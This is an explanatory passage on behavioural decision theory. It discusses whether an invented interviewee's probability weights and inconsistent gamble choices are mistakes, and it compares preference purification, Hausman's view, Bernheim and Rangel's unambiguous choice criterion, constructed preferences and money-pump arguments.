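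The last two rows of the table partly answer the objection. In these versions, 1,200 people saw tickets marked with dollar amounts instead of a simple formula, so they had to set up the calculation themselves. Even with the reminder, they chose the smaller amount in 27% of the riskless questions. The task was still hard enough to cause many errors, but the errors no longer followed the pattern. But these people chose between two options, whereas Oprea's participants stated valuations, so the result doesn't settle what caused the errors in his experiment.

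Bernheim and colleagues considered three other explanations under which people's choices between gambles could be improved. People might misread the gambles and the riskless questions in the same way, use the same shortcuts in both, or make the same calculation errors. The evidence is against all three. After the version with a reminder, 82% of people said they had done calculations for the riskless questions, but only 48% said so for the gambles. Those who calculated for the riskless questions showed little of the pattern there but still showed it clearly with gambles. Calculation errors didn't favour either option.

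Some of the remaining match seems to come from people who doubted their own arithmetic. In another experiment, the researchers varied which amount people had to calculate. When the second option paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. Others may have known there was no risk but used their feelings about gambles to avoid calculating. Neither explanation implies that people's choices between real gambles could be improved.

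The interviewer can build a mirror of each of the invented interviewee's two questions.

| Question | Safer option in the original | Riskier option in the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror of the certainty question | $400 | 45% of $1,000, which is $450 |
| Mirror of the scaled-down question | 20% of $400, which is $80 | 9% of $1,000, which is $90 |

The interviewer would show her the percentages without working out the dollar amounts, and she would be certain to receive the amount she chose. If she takes the $400 and then the 9%, she has repeated her common ratio pattern in a case where the first choice costs her $50. The interviewer should then ask her what each option would have paid. If she says that she might have won nothing, she mistook the mirror for a gamble, and her choice is not evidence of an error in her original answers.

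If she knew that the payment was certain but guessed that 45% of $1,000 was less than $400, the interviewer should ask whether she judged the 45% chance the same way. If she did, that is a specific reason to doubt her original choice of the $400. If she takes the $450 and the $90 instead, she can evidently work out percentages when a question calls for it. She may still misjudge the same percentages when they are chances, so the interviewer can't yet conclude that her common ratio pattern is a preference.

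## Deciding which preferences to act on

The tests for misunderstanding may not show whether the invented interviewee's probability weights are a mistake, and she may want advice anyway. Suppose she can have $420 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000. An adviser who treats her weights as a preference uses them to compare the options, while one who treats them as a mistake keeps the nearly straight utility curve inferred with them but counts the 50% chance as 50%.

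| How the adviser treats her weights | $420 for certain | 50% chance of $1,000 | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a preference | 0.44 | 0.42 | Take the $420 |
| As a mistake | 0.44 | 0.50 | Take the gamble |

The advice differs for any sure amount between $400 and about $480. Her original function, which had no weights, also gives the $420 a higher utility than the gamble, 0.52 to 0.50. In her first answer, she said the gamble was worth only $400 to her. An adviser who recommends the gamble is therefore overruling her direct statement because of a theory about how she arrived at it.

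### Correcting the mistakes

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would recommend the gamble. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the kind of case Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker had in mind. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about gambles on health. The answers conflict with expected utility, and nobody can go back over them with the patient. Bleichrodt and his coauthors correct the answers because they attribute the conflict to the method of measurement.

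Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Its supporters treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better choices, similarly describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

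Bleichrodt and his coauthors assume that people have true underlying preferences, though they call even this controversial. They defend their method as the best available when someone has to decide from "quick and dirty data". That defence is stronger when deciding for the unconscious patient than for the interviewee, who can answer more questions.

### The objection that there is no inner rational agent

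Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, for example, several suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an outsider can rank the tariffs without knowing anything else about the customer.

Most inconsistent choices come with no such ranking. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Other students, who chose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

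Probability weights raise the same problem. The weights would be an error if a person knew her utilities, set out to calculate expected utility and put the wrong probabilities into the sum. Infante and colleagues find it implausible that people answer Allais's problem this way. The experimenter has told them the probabilities, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will say so if asked. People choose as if they held false beliefs about the chances, but that describes only their choices, not their reasoning. Expected utility likewise approximates people's choices fairly well, and nobody has shown that people who satisfy it reason better than those who don't.

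Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To show that removing the faults might not produce consistent preferences, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows that the position of the food is no reason to prefer it. He also knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front.

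An adviser can still use the corrected function without claiming that the client had it all along. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and compare it to an economic model in which every job seeker has one home. Some people have two homes or none, so the economist has to classify them somehow, but doesn't claim to have found out where they truly live. A physician could likewise adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility theory, but would then have to defend the result as a convenient basis for a decision rather than as the patient's own view.

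### Hausman's reply

Hausman regards a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered, and judgements can be wrong. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three criticisms he finds in the argument against purification: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose rather than try to satisfy them.

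Hausman denies that identifying a mistake requires an inner agent. In his example, a man cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so we can infer that he would really rather have fruit than cake. Hausman describes this inference as an account of what matters most to "this flesh-and-blood individual", which the man himself can affirm or dispute. However, Hausman rejects Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's correction as question-begging.

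Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman's paper of the same title, describes the man in more detail. He values his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. What he affirms depends on where he is when asked. Asking him which setting shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the setting.

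The objection is strongest when the adviser knows only the pattern of choices. If the interviewee says that she turned down the 45% chance because 45% of $1,000 is less than $400, the adviser has found a false belief, and her case resembles that of the customer who misread the tariffs. The adviser can correct her arithmetic without a theory of an inner agent, and she can then choose again, so no formula is needed to work out what she would choose without the error.

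### Accepting an incomplete ranking

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* groups approaches by how they use behaviour to identify the preferences that matter for welfare. Some economists assume that these preferences don't depend on context, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define preference in terms of people's choices. They describe each choice by its set of options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser doesn't count as part of the options. Examples are the order of a menu and a number that someone mentioned beforehand. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

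When asked for a certainty equivalent, the invented interviewee valued a 50% chance of $1,000 at $400, but when asked for a probability equivalent, she valued $400 the same as a 60% chance of $1,000. We assume her choices would follow whichever question the interviewer had used, and we treat the type of question as the ancillary condition.

| Options | Choice implied by her certainty equivalent | Choice implied by her probability equivalent | Unambiguous choice |
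| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 or a 45% chance of $1,000 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| $400 or a 55% chance of $1,000 | Gamble | $400 | None |
| $400 or a 65% chance of $1,000 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| $420 or a 50% chance of $1,000 | $420 | $420 | $420 |

Bernheim and Rangel would have the adviser follow the unambiguous choices and accept that the second row has no answer. In the last row, which is the advice example, she takes the $420 under both types of question, so it is the better option by this criterion, even if her weights explain why she takes it.

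The criterion also leaves her common ratio pattern alone, because the two questions share no option and Bernheim and Rangel don't require independence.

P* can't contain a cycle, even when the person's choices do. In one of their examples, a person picks a over b, b over c and c over a, and picks a when all three are available. Then a P* b and b P* c, but c P* a fails because the person sometimes picks a when c is available. More generally, if every option in a set were ranked below another option in the set under P*, the person could never choose anything from that set. The argument needs a choice from the full set, so an adviser who has asked only about pairs may still find a cycle.

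Two options can be unranked without being equally good. The interviewee's $400 is unranked against both a 52% and a 58% chance of $1,000, although she obviously prefers the 58% chance.

An adviser can reach more verdicts by discarding some choices as suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would do this when other evidence shows that the person misread the options, perhaps through inattention, poor memory or a bad forecast. Their example is Americans in Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but step into the road after looking only to the left. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that contradicts the person's sound choices. This definition is narrower than the one used here, since someone might correct a choice for reasons unrelated to misreading the options.

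If the interviewee misunderstood the probability question, for instance, the interviewer could discard her answer of 60% and keep her answer of $400. The 55% chance would then be better than $400. Infante and colleagues consider discarding choices a form of purification too, and find the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" unless some choices are discarded. The criterion becomes less helpful as the interviewer asks in more ways, because each new way can add conflicts but can't remove any.

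One could instead let her decide which of her conflicting answers should count. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this decision is just another choice, which may depend on the circumstances in which she makes it, and that nothing in the choices themselves gives it more authority. Benjamin and colleagues give reconsidered choices more weight because people make them in conditions closer to full deliberation without error. They acknowledge that they are assuming these choices are also closer to the ones people would make under ideal conditions, which might not be true if conditions improve only partway.

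### Helping to build a preference

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff argue that people often have no ready-made preference about an unfamiliar choice and construct one when asked. The question, the order of the options and the interviewer's explanations all shape the preference they construct. If the interviewee had never compared $420 with an even chance of $1,000, she may have had no preference between them before the interview, and so none to recover from her answers.

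The interviewer's task is then to help her build a preference she can defend, as Bell, Raiffa and Tversky recommend. SuperReasoner is in a similar position. He could make his choices consistent by settling on cake or fruit, but it would make little sense to say that Joe had held that preference all along.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, applies this idea to the theory itself. He argues that evidence of people breaking Savage's axioms bears on whether they ought to follow them, which many theorists had assumed it did not. His reason is that Savage's case for the axioms depends on factual assumptions, some of which experiments have refuted. On Shafer's constructive view, people make up their probabilities and preferences as they think a problem through, and also construct the simplified version of the problem that they analyse. An expected-utility calculation is then an argument by analogy,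 which compares the person's decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always persuasive, and sometimes a different argument is better.

The interviewee's questions are already gambles, so she has little reason to object that the comparison leaves out half of her problem. A client choosing between two jobs could object, because someone must first decide which outcomes to list and how likely each one is. She may find it more helpful to ask which job she could leave more easily if it went badly.

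The interviewer has a lot of influence when preferences are constructed during the interview. One interviewer might lead her to the $420 and another to the gamble, and each could produce a consistent utility function. If she can defend a preference, she should therefore still hold it with a different interviewer and different amounts, and be able to explain it without repeating what the interviewer told her. Some preferences will fail these checks. In other cases, opposite preferences may both pass, and she can reasonably choose either.

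### Whether inconsistency can be exploited

Some theorists would say that an adviser can't let a person keep whatever preferences she is happy to defend, because someone could exploit inconsistencies in them with a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that together leave her worse off.

A trader could exploit the gap between the interviewee's two equivalents. Suppose she holds a 60% chance of $1,000. The trader offers a fixed $400 and asks what chance of $1,000 would match it. She says 60%, so for a few extra cents she swaps her gamble for the $400. The trader then offers a fixed 50% chance of $1,000 and asks what it is worth. She says $400, and for another small bonus she buys it. She now has a 50% chance instead of a 60% chance, which lowers her expected winnings by $100. A trader could exploit preference reversals similarly. Someone who chooses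 the likelier of two bets, but prices it at $3.50 and the other at $5, could sell the likelier bet for $3.50, buy the other for $5 and swap it back for the likelier one, losing $1.50.

The common ratio pattern needs a pump with two stages. The interviewee starts with a 20% chance of $400.

1. The trader offers her a 9% chance of $1,000 instead, for a fee of $1. She prefers it and pays.
2. A first draw gives her a 20% chance of staying in. If she stays in, she holds a 45% chance of $1,000, since 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09.
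3. Before the second draw, the trader offers her $400 for certain in place of the 45% chance, for another $1. As in the certainty question, she prefers the $400 and pays.

She now has $400 if she got through the first draw and nothing if she didn't. Her original 20% chance would have given her the same result, but she has paid the trader $1 or $2. The trader could charge much more at the third step. Under her weighted function, the 45% chance is worth only about $375, so she would pay up to $25 to swap it for the $400.

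The trader can't exploit simple risk aversion this way. An expected-utility maximizer could also take the $420 over the 50% chance, and her original utility function ranks the $420 higher. Her weights can cost her money only when they make her want one thing before a draw and another after it.

One reply to the two-stage pump is that she could foresee it. If she knows she will want the $400 later, she knows the first trade will only bring her back to where she started, less the fees, so she can refuse it and lose nothing. But she then keeps a 20% chance of $400 when she would rather have had a 9% chance of $1,000, and she might pay someone to stop the trader from making the second offer, which an expected-utility maximizer would never need to do.

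She could also do what Buchak suggests for Rhoda, and plan from the start to keep the 9% chance and turn down the $400 when it comes.

A more fundamental reply is that the third step does not repeat the certainty question. The interviewee has just survived a draw with an 80% chance of leaving her with nothing, and if she cares about what might have happened, that may change how she sees the $400. Benjamin and colleagues' students kept making this kind of distinction. If she makes it too, she may want to keep the 45% chance, which would stop the pump. The interviewer can find out by asking her to choose after a real first draw.

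Safety from money pumps doesn't require a utility function either. Infante and colleagues give the example of someone who never trades what they own, whatever they are offered. Nobody can pump this person, but no single ranking of the options explains what they end up with, because they keep whatever they started with. If the interviewee were caught in the two-stage pump, she couldn't infer from that which of her common ratio answers to change, because changing either one would stop the pump.

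Advisers can make the same mistake as their clients. Bernheim and Rangel prove that an adviser can't be led in a circle if they call x better than y only when x P* y, and call x no worse than y only when the client never chooses y without also being willing to choose x. An adviser who swaps options merely because P* doesn't rank them has no such guarantee, and might move the interviewee from a 58% chance to $400, and then from $400 to a 52% chance.

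### When the person keeps the deviation

Suppose the interviewee has described the tickets correctly, heard Savage's argument and Allais's, and still keeps both common ratio answers. She also says she would take the $420.

An adviser who regards expected utility as the standard of rational choice will still think the gamble is better for her, and can tell her so and show her the calculation. Acting on that view against her wishes is harder to justify because, unlike the unconscious patient, she can say that she disagrees. The adviser would need to show that the axioms bind her and are not just the adviser's own rule for making decisions.

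Following Hausman, the adviser would ask what matters most to her and whether her answers serve it. If she needs the money for rent and $420 would cover it, her choice fits her aims. If she says she only wants to end the year with as much money as possible, taking the $420 each time in a long series of similar offers would work against that aim, and the adviser should tell her so. She might still dispute the adviser's account of what she wants, and Hausman would count that as evidence against the account.

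Infante and colleagues wouldn't call her answers errors. An adviser who agrees with them can keep the weights in her function, or omit them and tell her that this is a simplification. Sugden has also proposed a criterion that respects people's choices without referring to underlying preferences. He suggests that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

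For Bernheim and Rangel, her answers already counted because she understood the options correctly when she chose, so her reflection gives them no extra weight. The adviser should recommend the $420 and change that advice only if new evidence shows that she misread something. Where her answers conflict, as with $400 and the 55% chance, the adviser shouldn't claim to have a recommendation.

If the interview helped create the preference, the interviewer should write down the person's reasons along with her weights. A rule she worked out for prizes of up to $1,000 may not suit decisions about her pension, and the reasons will help her judge whether it does. If a decision comes in stages, she should also settle beforehand which later offers she will refuse, because keeping the deviation could cost her money in such decisions.
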